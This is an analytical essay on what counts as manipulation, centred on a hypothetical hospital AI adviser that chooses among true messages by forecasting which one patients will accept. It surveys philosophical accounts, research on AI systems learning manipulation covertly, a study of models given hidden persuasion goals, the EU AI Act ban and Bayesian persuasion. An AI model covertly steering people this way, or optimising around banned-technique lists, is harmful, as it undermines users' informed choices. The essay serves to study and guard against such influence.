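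In another of Cohen's cases, Gabby doesn't mind whether she ends up with option A or option D, but her friend Daphne would benefit greatly from D. Daphne gives her good, honest reasons to choose B, later to move on to C, and finally to settle on D. Gabby never notices the plan and never reasons badly. An adviser could do the same by sending only accurate messages that recommend a consultation, then a scan, and then surgery. Cohen considers Daphne's plan manipulative, but an account on which manipulation must involve a mistake can't explain why.

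The forecasts suggest that some patients make mistakes, but they do not show which message causes them. Messages m₁ and m₂ report the same facts, yet among 100 patients with these forecasts, at least 15 would refuse after m₁ and accept after m₂. Unless these patients are nearly indifferent, one of their two answers is probably mistaken. The mention of survivors in m₂ may make the danger seem remote, so that they accept too readily. Or the mention of deaths in m₁ may frighten them out of an operation they have good reason to want, in which case m₂ would prevent a mistake. Message m₃ adds information, so a patient who changes her mind after reading it may be responding sensibly. On this account, the hospital manipulates her only if the message works by leading her into a mistake.

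### Manipulation without a definition

Felicia Ackerman argued that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation, which she called its "combinatorial vagueness". If she is right, the search for a definition is misguided. Others avoid a full definition for practical reasons. Barnhill suggested in 2022 that for many purposes it is more useful to identify what bothers people about an influence and ask whether that is a problem. Sunstein also doubts that a single definition will cover every case. *Defining Manipulation* offers a working definition for many cases: influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice.

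Shlomo Cohen has developed the most detailed theory of this type. He regards manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that we classify cases by how closely they resemble clear examples. He argues in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (Cohen, 2025) that argument is too entangled with other kinds of influence for us to define manipulation by contrast with rational persuasion. He thinks we see an influence as manipulation because it looks like operating a machine.

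According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he lists several features that strengthen this image. The influencer intends to operate the target in this way, gets into her head, exploits her psychological vulnerabilities and isn't open about it. The influence also has effects she doesn't want and isn't what people would expect in the situation.

The adviser's table of forecasts fits the image very well, because the staff can use it like a set of controls, picking the message that gives the result they want. A hospital that prepares personal forecasts also takes a great deal of interest in how people's minds work, and another of Cohen's examples suggests that this interest matters to whether it manipulates them. A grumpy man tells a passer-by that he doesn't know the way to the market, purely to avoid a conversation. Cohen thinks the man lies to the passer-by without manipulating him,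 because he takes no interest in how the passer-by's mind works.

But detailed prediction doesn't make everything the adviser does look like operating a machine. Suppose the patient asks how many people die in the operation, and the adviser sends m₁ even though it forecasts that she will probably refuse. It has predicted her just as closely, but it didn't use the forecast to choose the message. Or suppose it predicts which of several explanations she will understand best and sends that one, as a good teacher would. It does use that forecast to choose, but to help her understand rather than to get a particular answer.

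The comparison is much stronger when the staff use forecasts to get the decision they want. Even then, some of Cohen's features may be missing, because she may welcome the result and a love of gardening is hardly a vulnerability.

The image may also depend on who is looking. An engineer who sees the table may think of a control panel, while the patient sees only a considerate letter. Cohen's theory allows reasonable disagreement about cases, but this one arises because the engineer knows more, and showing the patient the table might well change her mind.

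### When and why manipulation is wrong

Even if m₃ is manipulative, it might not be wrong to send it. Sunstein separates the question of whether an act is manipulative from whether it is wrong, and says that a doctor might manipulate a patient for the sake of her health. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. It might be permissible, for example, for an interrogator to manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On one view, manipulation always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. Marcia Baron holds that there is only a presumption against manipulation. This presumption sometimes doesn't apply, as seems true of a feint in sport, and other considerations can outweigh it when it does.

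Harm is the most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong when it is. If the operation is bad for the patient and m₃ leads her to have it, the hospital has harmed her. But harm can't be the only explanation, because people who agree that manipulating someone was good for her still argue about whether it was wrong.

Many philosophers therefore appeal to autonomy. One difficulty is that manipulation can support a person's own decision. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has resolved to leave an abusive partner, and when her resolve weakens, a friend manipulates her into sticking to it. It would still have been better to help her without manipulation. Defenders of the autonomy explanation can reply that the friend briefly undermined her autonomy but protected it overall. Similarly, m₃ would be easier to defend if the patient had already decided on surgery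 and told the hospital that she was afraid of losing her nerve.

On another account, manipulators treat people as things. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator uses reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason is as useful as a good one if it works. Ranking messages by how likely a person is to accept them is uncomfortably close to this, even though the hospital uses only true and relevant messages. Renzo argues that manipulators use a person's ability to reason as a means to their own ends. He thinks they do this even when they are trying to help, because they impose the goal of helping her instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue her own ends.

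Cohen rejects this explanation. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (Cohen, 2025), he argues that treating others as if they were machines need not be disrespectful, and that manipulation often helps people to be polite and to protect one another's privacy. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he also describes manipulation as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate when rational persuasion would be ineffective or counterproductive. These are good reasons to tolerate a white lie at dinner, but they offer less support for a hospital manipulating its patients when it could give them a balanced account of the operation.

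Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, objects to manipulation on grounds of dignity, autonomy and welfare. Manipulators displace people's choices about their own lives. If people usually know best what is good for them, as many opponents of paternalism believe, they will tend to do worse when someone else effectively chooses for them.

Patricia Greenspan suggested in 2003 that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. On her view, the same careful selection of facts could be wrong in a hospital but acceptable at a car dealership, because patients expect a hospital to help them decide, while buyers expect a dealer to stress a car's good points.

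### Comparing the verdicts

The table gives each account's verdict on sending m₃ once, without explaining how the adviser chose it.

| Account | Does the hospital manipulate the patient? | What could change or settle the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strict version | No | A message that worked without her thinking about it |
| Hidden influence | Probably | Telling her how the adviser chose the message |
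| Trickery | Unclear | Whether it distorts her attention or emotions, and whether the staff intend that |
| Pressure | Not by pressure | Repeated messages or signs of disapproval |
| Gorin's reason-tracking account | Probably | A method that responds to whether she has good reason to accept |
| Renzo's interference account | Unclear | Whether the staff intend her to respond badly to her reasons |
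| Noggle's mistake account | Unclear | Whether the message works by leading her into a mistake |
| Cohen's cluster concept | Close resemblance, but no sharp boundary | The purpose of the forecasts, her vulnerabilities and what she would want |

When the answer is unclear, it is usually because the case doesn't specify what the staff intend or what reasons the patient has. Predicting more accurately how she will respond wouldn't reveal either. An auditor might learn the staff's intentions from their instructions to the adviser, and a long conversation with the patient might reveal how much her garden matters to her.

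Some of the disagreement would remain even then. Suppose the audit shows that the hospital wanted to fill its operating theatres, and the conversation shows that the patient reasoned well and had good reason to accept. Gorin's definition would still count this as manipulation because of the hospital's motive, while Noggle's would not, because the patient made no mistake. The definitions would also differ on a human surgeon who chose the same true sentence for the same reason.

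## Definitions of manipulation rebuilt for machines

The hospital's staff have intentions, but the adviser may not. Suppose the staff told it only to raise acceptances, and it learned from past patients that mentioning a hobby works. Then nobody intended to use this patient's garden to influence her. Renzo's account and Noggle's 1996 account both depend on what the influencer intends, and philosophers dispute whether an AI system can intend anything. On such accounts, we may have to settle that dispute before we can say whether the adviser manipulated her.

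### Three ways to include machines

In "Manipulative machines", a chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson consider three approaches to machine manipulation. The conservative approach is to adjust an existing theory of manipulation slightly to cover machines. The dismissive approach is to say that it doesn't matter much whether machines literally manipulate people, provided that describing them this way helps us make sense of our dealings with them, as when we say that a chess program "wants" our queen. The ameliorative approach, which Pepp and her colleagues tentatively prefer, is to change the concept of manipulation so that it makes better sense of what machines do.

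Intention normally distinguishes manipulation from accidental influence, so a definition that doesn't require intention needs another way to tell them apart. Pepp and her colleagues propose that behaviour is manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to have the influence in question. In one of their cases, someone forms a false belief by mistaking a streak of mud for a crack. The mud hasn't manipulated her, because its tendency to look like a crack is no part of why it is there.

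Unlike the mud, the adviser passes this test, because it sends m₃ on the forecast that 80% of such patients will accept. A system that made no explicit forecasts could also pass. If past patients accepted more often after reading about their hobbies, and training therefore strengthened the system's tendency to mention hobbies, the system now mentions them partly because of their effect on acceptance, even if nobody at the hospital has noticed.

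But many harmless things also meet the condition. A smoke alarm, for example, is loud partly because loud noises get people out of bed. A full definition must therefore add something. The ameliorative response is to ask what we want the concept for. A concept used to blame people may reasonably require intention, but one used to protect patients from software could omit that requirement, since a patient may need protection even if nobody meant to mislead her.

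I doubt one concept could serve every purpose equally well, and a broader concept also loses some of its moral force. People resent a human manipulator partly for the attitude behind the act. Anyone who drops intention from the definition therefore needs a new explanation of why the influence is objectionable.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as purposeful influence whose means are not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the target. The purpose can be a function rather than anyone's intention. For example, a website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping subscribers, whatever its designers intended. Klenk's main example is YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, which selects videos to keep people watching. It might offer someone an extremist video regardless of whether they have a reason to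 watch it.

Good arguments can be manipulative on this view. Klenk borrows a case from Gorin in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the most effective way to win. She would drop them if something else worked better. Klenk used to call this attitude "carelessness" but changed the term to "indifference" because manipulators often plan carefully.

A system that engineers train only to maximise acceptances seems bound to meet this definition, since nothing but the expected response explains its choice of message. It could still happen to choose the most informative message, as the politician happens to choose good arguments. The result is less clear if the hospital also rewards the adviser for informing patients. Suppose it scores each message as

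P(accept) + λ × P(understand),

where "understand" means that the patient can state the death rate correctly afterwards, and λ sets how much that matters. Let the forecasts of understanding be 90% for m₁, 80% for m₂ and 50% for m₃, whose cheerful ending distracts people from the figure.

| λ | Score of m₁ | Score of m₂ | Score of m₃ | Message sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 | m₃ |
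| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.05 | m₃ |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.30 | m₂ |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.20 | 1.80 | m₁ |

When λ is 0.5, the adviser's objective includes understanding, but the patient gets the same message as before. When λ is 1, understanding rules out m₃, but acceptance still puts m₂ ahead of m₁. Klenk asks whether revealing reasons plays a decisive role in the choice, and it is debatable whether it does so here. So a system that maximises responses need not be indifferent to reasons, but it will be unless someone builds a concern for them into its objective or into the set of messages it may send. (If the response it maximises is itself a correct answer about the risks, the two aims nearly coincide.)

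Klenk suggests comparing the chosen message with the one that a system trying to reveal reasons would have chosen. This test would be practical, but it can disagree with his definition. The politician would pass it because she uses the arguments an honest colleague would have used. Klenk also accepts that his view must avoid classing generative AI as manipulative too broadly. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's approval of their answers, and people can approve of an answer without having seen a reason.

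### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four dimensions that a definition of manipulation might use, rather than offering a single definition, and explains why each is hard to measure. It focuses on manipulation that a system learns without its designers wanting it to.

A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so increases its reward in training. It may still not act on that incentive, because it may have too little data or ability to discover how. Manipulation also doesn't strictly require an incentive, since an untrained system producing random output could manipulate someone by chance.

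Intent is meant to exclude such flukes. Without claiming that a system has a mind, Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to it if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. One way to look for intent is to change the consequences and see whether the behaviour adapts. If engineers gave the adviser a simulated patient who hates gardening, and it switched to talking about her grandchildren, that would be some evidence of intent. Researchers haven't agreed on how much evidence is enough.

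Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they noticed is unreliable, because the question may prompt them to say they did. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who is aware of an influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. A teenager who nags his parents is a counterexample, since they see the influence and resist it, but he isn't coercing them.

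Measuring harm means comparing how a person fares with how she would have fared otherwise. For a recommender system, "otherwise" might mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's system or no platform at all. The hospital has the same difficulty choosing a baseline, because it has to tell the patient something. Depending on which message is the baseline, m₃ may have led her into a dangerous operation or m₁ may have frightened her out of a useful one.

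A definition could avoid this comparison by leaving out harm, but if it counted all intentional influence as manipulation, it would include software that chooses maths exercises to help children learn. The adviser that sends m₃ clearly has an incentive, plausibly has intent and is largely covert. No one can tell whether it does harm without first choosing a baseline.

### Diagrams of what a system has reason to control

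Incentives are the easiest of the four to treat mathematically. A causal influence diagram shows a system's decision, its reward and other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to work out what an AI system may have an incentive to observe or control. The system may have an incentive to control X if arrows lead from its decision to X and then from X to its reward.

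A simple diagram for the hospital has two such paths:

- message → what the patient knows → her decision → reward
- message → her mood → her decision → reward

The adviser may therefore have an incentive to control both her knowledge and her mood. The hospital could try to specify in the reward which moods are desirable, but that would be very hard to get right. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the incentive instead. It calls part of the world "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples.

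In the paper's example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does this to get the 10 points. The new method scores each action as if the person's position could not change, so pushing them gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent will use the short path, so it still responds to the person's position but has no incentive to change it.

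For the hospital, the method has these steps:

1. Treat the patient's mood as delicate and choose a default message, say m₁.
2. Estimate what her mood would be after m₁.
3. Score every message as if it left her in that mood but affected her knowledge as usual.
4. Send the message with the highest score.

Suppose m₁ leaves her frightened, while m₂ and m₃ leave her hopeful. Message m₂ contains no information that m₁ lacks, so it scores the same as m₁ when her mood is held fixed. Message m₃ also includes how soon people recover. Assume a frightened patient who knew this would accept with a probability of 65%.

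| Message | Forecast of acceptance | Score with her mood held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | 45% | 0.45 |
| m₂ | 60% | 0.45 |
| m₃ | 80% | 0.65 |

The method works as intended on m₂, whose hopeful wording no longer raises its score. But the adviser still sends m₃, and the patient still accepts with a probability of 80%, because m₃ still changes her mood. The method removes the reward for changing her mood without preventing the change. A version of m₃ that gave the same information in neutral language would also score 0.65, so the adviser would have no reason to prefer the neutral version.

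Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that the method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do it much harm. They demonstrated the problem in a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, but preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

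Even a truthful adviser is still rewarded for influencing the patient's decision through what she knows. It can choose the facts most likely to get a signature and leave out, for example, that the first six weeks are painful. The hospital could prevent this by treating her knowledge as delicate too, but every message would then score 0.45, and the adviser would have no grounds for choosing between them. Persuasion works by changing beliefs, so a method that removes the reward for all such changes also removes the reward for informing her.

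The diagram also assumes that knowledge and mood are separate. If the patient becomes hopeful because she has learned that people recover quickly, her hope is a sensible response to good news, but the method would discount it just as it discounts hope that comes from clever wording. The 65% figure describes a patient who knows about the recovery times but feels as m₁ would make her feel, a combination that none of the three messages produces. Farquhar and colleagues note that for effects over more than one step, experiments alone generally can't supply such figures, although simulations can.

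### Google DeepMind's test for manipulation

To test a finished model for manipulation, developers need something they can count. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. They hold that this always does some harm, even if it fails to change the person's mind. So when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, they measured the model's methods and its results separately.

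In nine studies, participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some chatted with a model that had a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others chatted with a model that had the same kind of goal, no instructions to manipulate, and an instruction not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many of the people who initially leaned the other way switched to the side that the model or the cards favoured.

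| Subject | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Health supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Participants could also act on their views with small sums of money. In the investment studies, 62% of those who talked to the model instructed to manipulate them staked part of a bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 60% of those who talked to the model given only a goal and 52% of those given the cards.

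Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of those from the model given only a goal. Yet the two models did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, which doesn't show that they backfired.

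The techniques are also hard to recognise. The judging model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on difficult ones. On a small sample of hard cases, experts' agreement with the judging model was 0.15 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and their agreement with lay raters was slightly below chance. This suggests that listing specific techniques turns some of the disagreement about manipulation into disagreement about the techniques, such as what counts as an appeal to fear.

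Our adviser would do well on this test. Message m₃ contains none of the eight techniques, and the measure of success includes honest persuasion as well as manipulation. The test also wouldn't count the hidden goal, which both models had. If manipulation is hidden influence, much of what the second model did could be manipulative, including many responses in which the judge found nothing. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised techniques to future work.

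### The European prohibition

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI. Article 5(1)(a), as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The system must also have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only where the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

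The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the Act's prohibitions. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. They divide each prohibition into conditions, and Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that a practice must meet all of them to be banned.

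The Commission's original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament sought to add manipulative and deceptive ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. The phrase "or the effect" fits that reading well, though "purposefully" fits it less easily. If the reading is right, the law is closer to Klenk and to Pepp and her colleagues than to philosophers who think manipulation requires intention, and a hospital couldn't defend itself just by saying that the adviser had discovered the technique on its own.

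The forecasts would help show the effect on behaviour, but harm is harder to establish. Suppose 35 patients who would have refused after m₁ accept after m₃. If they face the usual risk, three or four of them will die in the operation. But some might have died sooner without it, and if the operation does these patients more good than harm, the hospital may not meet the condition of significant harm even if it manipulated them. A regulator would also have to decide whether selecting a true sentence for its predicted effect is a manipulative technique, and philosophers disagree about that.

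Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't cover research or testing before a system goes on the market, except testing in the real world. Engineers could therefore try manipulative messages on simulated patients, but the exemption wouldn't cover a randomised trial on real patients.

### Doing without a definition

Some philosophers think much of this effort is unnecessary. If Gibert is right that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, we can look for that right directly. Barnhill suggests a similar method, which is to start from what bothers people about an influence. A hospital could ban false urgency, nightly reminders and the use of private writing without first deciding whether any of them is manipulation. Likewise, a developer could use Akbulut and colleagues' list of techniques to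 reduce false promises without accepting their definition of manipulation.

This seems right for practices whose faults people can already describe. It helps less with m₃. If the complaint is that the hospital read the patient's private writing, it no longer applies if she mentions her garden to the adviser herself. If the complaint is that the hospital infringed her right to decide without manipulation, we still need to define manipulation. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk instead describes manipulated behaviour as behaviour explained by an injustice. On this account, technology can manipulate people without having intentions, but we would still have to decide whether choosing true sentences for their effect is unjust.

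Lists of banned practices also work less well when a system is optimising against them. If the hospital penalises the adviser for eight techniques and rewards it for signatures, the adviser has an incentive to find a ninth. Whoever judges whether the ninth belongs on the list will need some idea of what the first eight had in common, though not a complete definition. Klenk asks whether the aim of revealing reasons explains the choice of message. That question might be enough to identify a new technique as suspicious, even if it is too broad to serve as a law.

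## Choosing which truths to tell when every message has a known effect

Anyone who objects to the hospital's sending m₃ presumably thinks it should have done something else. One argument implies that nothing else would have been any better, because an adviser that can predict people can't avoid steering them. It runs as follows:

1. The adviser has to do something. It can send one of its messages or stay silent, and silence has an effect too.
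2. It knows the probable effect of each option.
3. Anyone who chooses between options with known effects is choosing an effect.
4. So the adviser can't avoid steering the patient.

Some people go further and conclude that the adviser can't avoid manipulating her. On their view, even showing her slides instead of plain text would be manipulation if it knew the format would change her answer.

Suppose the adviser forecasts a 50% chance that the patient will accept if it sends her nothing. Compared with silence, m₁ lowers her chance of accepting by 5 percentage points, m₂ raises it by 10 and m₃ by 30. Silence isn't neutral either, because it leaves her with her existing beliefs, which may come from an alarming newspaper story.

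The adviser can hardly avoid doing something. The hospital could switch it off and send the patient to a surgeon, but the adviser could forecast the effect of that too. Still, a person who stays silent isn't always responsible for the result. A retired surgeon who sits next to the patient on a bus and says nothing hasn't steered her, even if speaking up would have changed her mind. The hospital can't claim the same about its own silence, because it has a duty to inform her.

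No one has shown that existing systems can predict the effect of each option as accurately as this adviser is assumed to. Even with better systems, the hospital would have some control over which predictions its adviser made or used. Engineers could build an adviser that never calculated P(accept | m), or keep the forecasts away from the part that writes to patients. This way of avoiding the problem is slightly uncomfortable, because a surgeon doesn't treat patients better by choosing not to learn how her words affect them.

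### Foreseeing an effect and selecting for it

The weakest step is the claim that choosing an option with a known effect means choosing the effect. A dentist may foresee that explaining a root canal will frighten his patient, but he isn't explaining it in order to frighten her. He would give the same explanation to someone who found it reassuring.

We can test an adviser in the same way, by asking whether its choice would change if the forecasts did. An adviser that sends m₁ because the patient asked how many people die would still send it if m₁ became the message most likely to make her accept. Although that adviser can also foresee what she will probably do, only one that maximises acceptances selects its message for that effect, and it would switch whenever another message became more likely to make her accept.

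The argument resembles a common defence of nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive influences meant to get people to make better choices. A doctor has to describe an operation by its death rate or its survival rate, and if she gives both, one must come first. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. Some defenders of nudges conclude that choosing the arrangement deliberately isn't manipulative.

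The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example. Jones is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't help bumping into other passengers, but he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes. The fact that he couldn't avoid bumping into some people doesn't excuse his pushing the rival out. Renzo has made a similar argument.

The reply holds even if the adviser can predict the result of everything it could do, provided that it can choose for some reason other than the patient's answer. Jones's case may seem different because he had an innocent alternative, which was to stand still and let the crowd jostle people at random. But if he had known that someone would miss the interview wherever he stood, he could still have chosen the place nearest his own stop rather than the one that got rid of his rival.

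The distinction has limits. A foreseen effect can be bad enough to rule out an action, so a hospital that knows m₁ frightens people out of an operation they need can't excuse itself by saying it only answered their questions. The hospital can also select for an effect earlier. If its managers compare several ways of writing letters and adopt the one that fills the most operating theatres, they have selected for acceptances, even if the software that writes each letter is never given a forecast.

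Choosing truths for their effect is not always objectionable, since the effect may be that a patient understands. Good explainers and clever manipulators both simplify, leave things out and stress what matters most, and a manipulator can do this without saying anything false. The obvious difference is that the explainer leaves people with a better understanding. Sceptics reply that understanding is hard to measure, and that rewarding an AI for producing it means rewarding it for producing a particular state of mind. But teachers also aim to produce a state of mind, and they test for it reasonably well.

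### A truthful prosecutor and a rational judge

How an adviser selects its messages can matter even when they are all true. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a speaker can sway a listener without lying, even when the listener reasons perfectly and knows what the speaker is trying to do.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants each verdict to be right and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law then requires him to report the full result.

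If he learns nothing about the defendants, the judge acquits them all. If he establishes the truth in every case, she convicts 30%. He can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and sometimes does so when the defendant is innocent. Let q be the probability that it points to the guilt of an innocent person. By Bayes's rule, the probability that someone is guilty after such a result is

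0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This is at least 0.5 if 0.7q is at most 0.3, so the prosecutor can raise q as far as 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation then implicates all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60, even though she knows that half of them are innocent.

| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
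|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Establishes the truth in every case | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The prosecutor hasn't lied or hidden a result, and the judge knows he designed the investigation to maximise convictions. Even so, she convicts twice as many people as are guilty, and she is right no more often than if she had heard no evidence.

The trick works because rational updating only requires the judge's beliefs to average out to her starting belief. She starts with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty and ends at 0 in 40% of cases and at 0.5 in 60%, which still averages 0.3 (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5). The prosecutor can choose how her beliefs spread around that average. He arranges for her to be certain when she acquits and only just persuaded when she convicts, so that he uses no evidence to convince her more than he needs to.

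A hospital could do the same with a scan. Suppose 30 out of 100 patients with our patient's symptoms would benefit from the operation, and each of the 100 accepts it if she is at least 50% likely to benefit. If the hospital chooses a scan that works like the prosecutor's investigation, 60 patients will have the operation and 30 of them will gain nothing. If the operation kills 10 in 100 patients, about three of those 30 will die.

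The prosecutor can't design the investigation without predicting how the judge will decide. If she convicts only when she thinks guilt is at least 60% likely, an investigation that leaves her estimate at 50% wins no convictions, while one designed for her threshold would win a conviction in half of cases. Robertson studies judges who are averse to convicting the innocent and finds that the prosecutor can gain even when this aversion is extreme, but only if he doesn't underestimate it.

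The prosecutor also needs to know how likely the judge thinks guilt is before she hears the evidence. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge convicts when she is at least 50% sure of guilt, anywhere from about 20% to 70% of defendants could be guilty. If the true figure is 20%, an investigation designed for 30% leaves the judge only about 37% sure of guilt, so she acquits everyone. Detailed forecasts would remove much of this uncertainty, making it easier to persuade people with the truth.

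The judge has one protection. On average, a rational listener who knows how the speaker produced the evidence can't do worse by hearing it, because she could always ignore it. But Kamenica (2019), in a review of later research, stresses that the theory assumes people understand how information is generated. Suppose instead that the judge takes every incriminating fact as proof of guilt, and the prosecutor investigates each defendant until he finds one. Every report would be true, yet she would convict all 100 defendants and be right about only 30. The patient who reads m₃ is closer to this judge than to the rational one, since she doesn't know how the adviser chose her letter.

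Omission works similarly. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting the prosecutor conceal results wouldn't change the outcome if the judge can verify what he reports and knows which investigation he ran. She can treat his silence as a bad sign. A patient could likewise wonder why a letter about recovery doesn't mention pain, but only if she suspects there is something to say about it.

Real conversations are also much messier than the model. In reply to an economist's forum post about the model, also titled *Bayesian Persuasion*, someone doubted that anyone could define the set of possible states of the world in most practical cases. So we shouldn't expect to calculate a hospital's best scan as neatly as the prosecutor's best investigation. The example still refutes the general claim that true messages can't seriously distort a rational person's decisions.

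### Rules for choosing among true messages

If truth isn't enough, the adviser needs another rule for choosing what to send. The simplest is to answer only what the patient asks. If she asks how many people die, she gets m₁, and if she asks how many survive, she gets m₂. The patient then chooses the frame instead of the adviser, though perhaps by accident. She also can't ask about a drug treatment she has never heard of. Worse, her question might rest on a mistake. If she asks how soon after the operation she can stop taking pills that she will in fact need for life, the adviser has to correct her before it can answer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified in August how its models should handle false or unsupported premises.

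Another rule is to send whichever message makes the patient's beliefs most accurate. This would favour m₁ if patients remember the death rate best after reading it. But more accurate beliefs can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the operation would give her eight more months in her garden and a drug would give her six, but she expects 24 months from the operation and 12 from the drug.

| | Operation | Drug | What she chooses |
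|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 8 months | 6 months | |
| Her beliefs at first | 24 months | 12 months | Operation |
| Her beliefs after accurate evidence about the operation | 8 months | 12 months | Drug |

The evidence corrects her larger mistake but not her smaller one, so she gives up the better treatment for the worse one. If the adviser did this on purpose, we could reasonably call it manipulation, even though her understanding had improved. Telling her about the drug as well would solve the problem here, but no patient can read everything, so the adviser still has to choose which of her beliefs to correct.

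The adviser might instead send the information that is most valuable by the patient's own goals. Roughly, a fact is valuable if it leads her to a better choice than she would otherwise have made. This rule would stop the adviser from telling her only about the operation, because the result would be worse by her own goals. But the adviser would have to know those goals, which may be unclear even to her.

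The rule can also justify keeping things from her. Suppose she would rate her life at 70 out of 100 with the operation and 60 without it, and that learning about six painful weeks of recovery would lower the first figure to 65. She would still choose the operation, so the fact has no value for her decision, and the adviser could leave it out. Most people would want to be told anyway. We could count wanting to know as one of her goals, but then the adviser has to work out how much she wants to know and about what.

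The hospital could avoid these judgements by ignoring the forecast and either sending every patient the same letter or choosing one of the three messages at random. With a random choice, about 62% of patients like ours would accept. Either method stops the adviser from picking the message most likely to persuade a particular patient. But someone still has to write the standard letter or decide which messages go into the draw, and could use the forecasts to do it. A ban on all forecasts would also stop the adviser from finding the explanation that a frightened or confused patient would understand best, so it would make more sense to ban forecasts of whether patients will accept but allow forecasts of what they will understand.

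The patient could also set the rule herself. She might ask for death rates before survival rates, a full list of alternatives and no references to her hobbies. Unlike the other rules, this gives her some authority over how the hospital influences her. However, the adviser could predict what she would decide under each rule and recommend one on that basis. She may not know which rule would serve her well, and many patients would accept the hospital's default.

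Whatever rule a patient chose, the hospital could limit that problem by always giving her certain facts, such as the death rate, the main alternatives and what recovery involves. Specifying what an adequate explanation contains is probably easier than listing every way to mislead someone. Some computer security systems use a similar principle, blocking every program that isn't on an approved list.

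Finally, the hospital could use opposed advisers, one arguing for the operation and one against. The courtroom example suggests that this can work very well. Suppose a defence lawyer can order further investigations after the prosecutor reports. Of the 60 people whom the prosecutor's investigation incriminates, 30 are guilty. The defence could order a test that conclusively identifies one of the guilty and reveals nothing about anyone else. Just under half of the other 59 are then guilty (29 people), so the judge acquits all 59. Knowing this, the prosecutor does best to establish the truth in every case. He then gets 30 convictions that the defence can't undo, and the judge is always right.

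This result depends on a judge who calculates perfectly, and on a defence that goes last and can find out whatever it chooses. Two AI advisers competing for a real patient's signature might instead try to frighten or reassure her. If one was more persuasive, she could follow that adviser rather than the better argument. Neither adviser would have a reason to mention the drug unless it helped their side, so a third adviser might have to argue for it.

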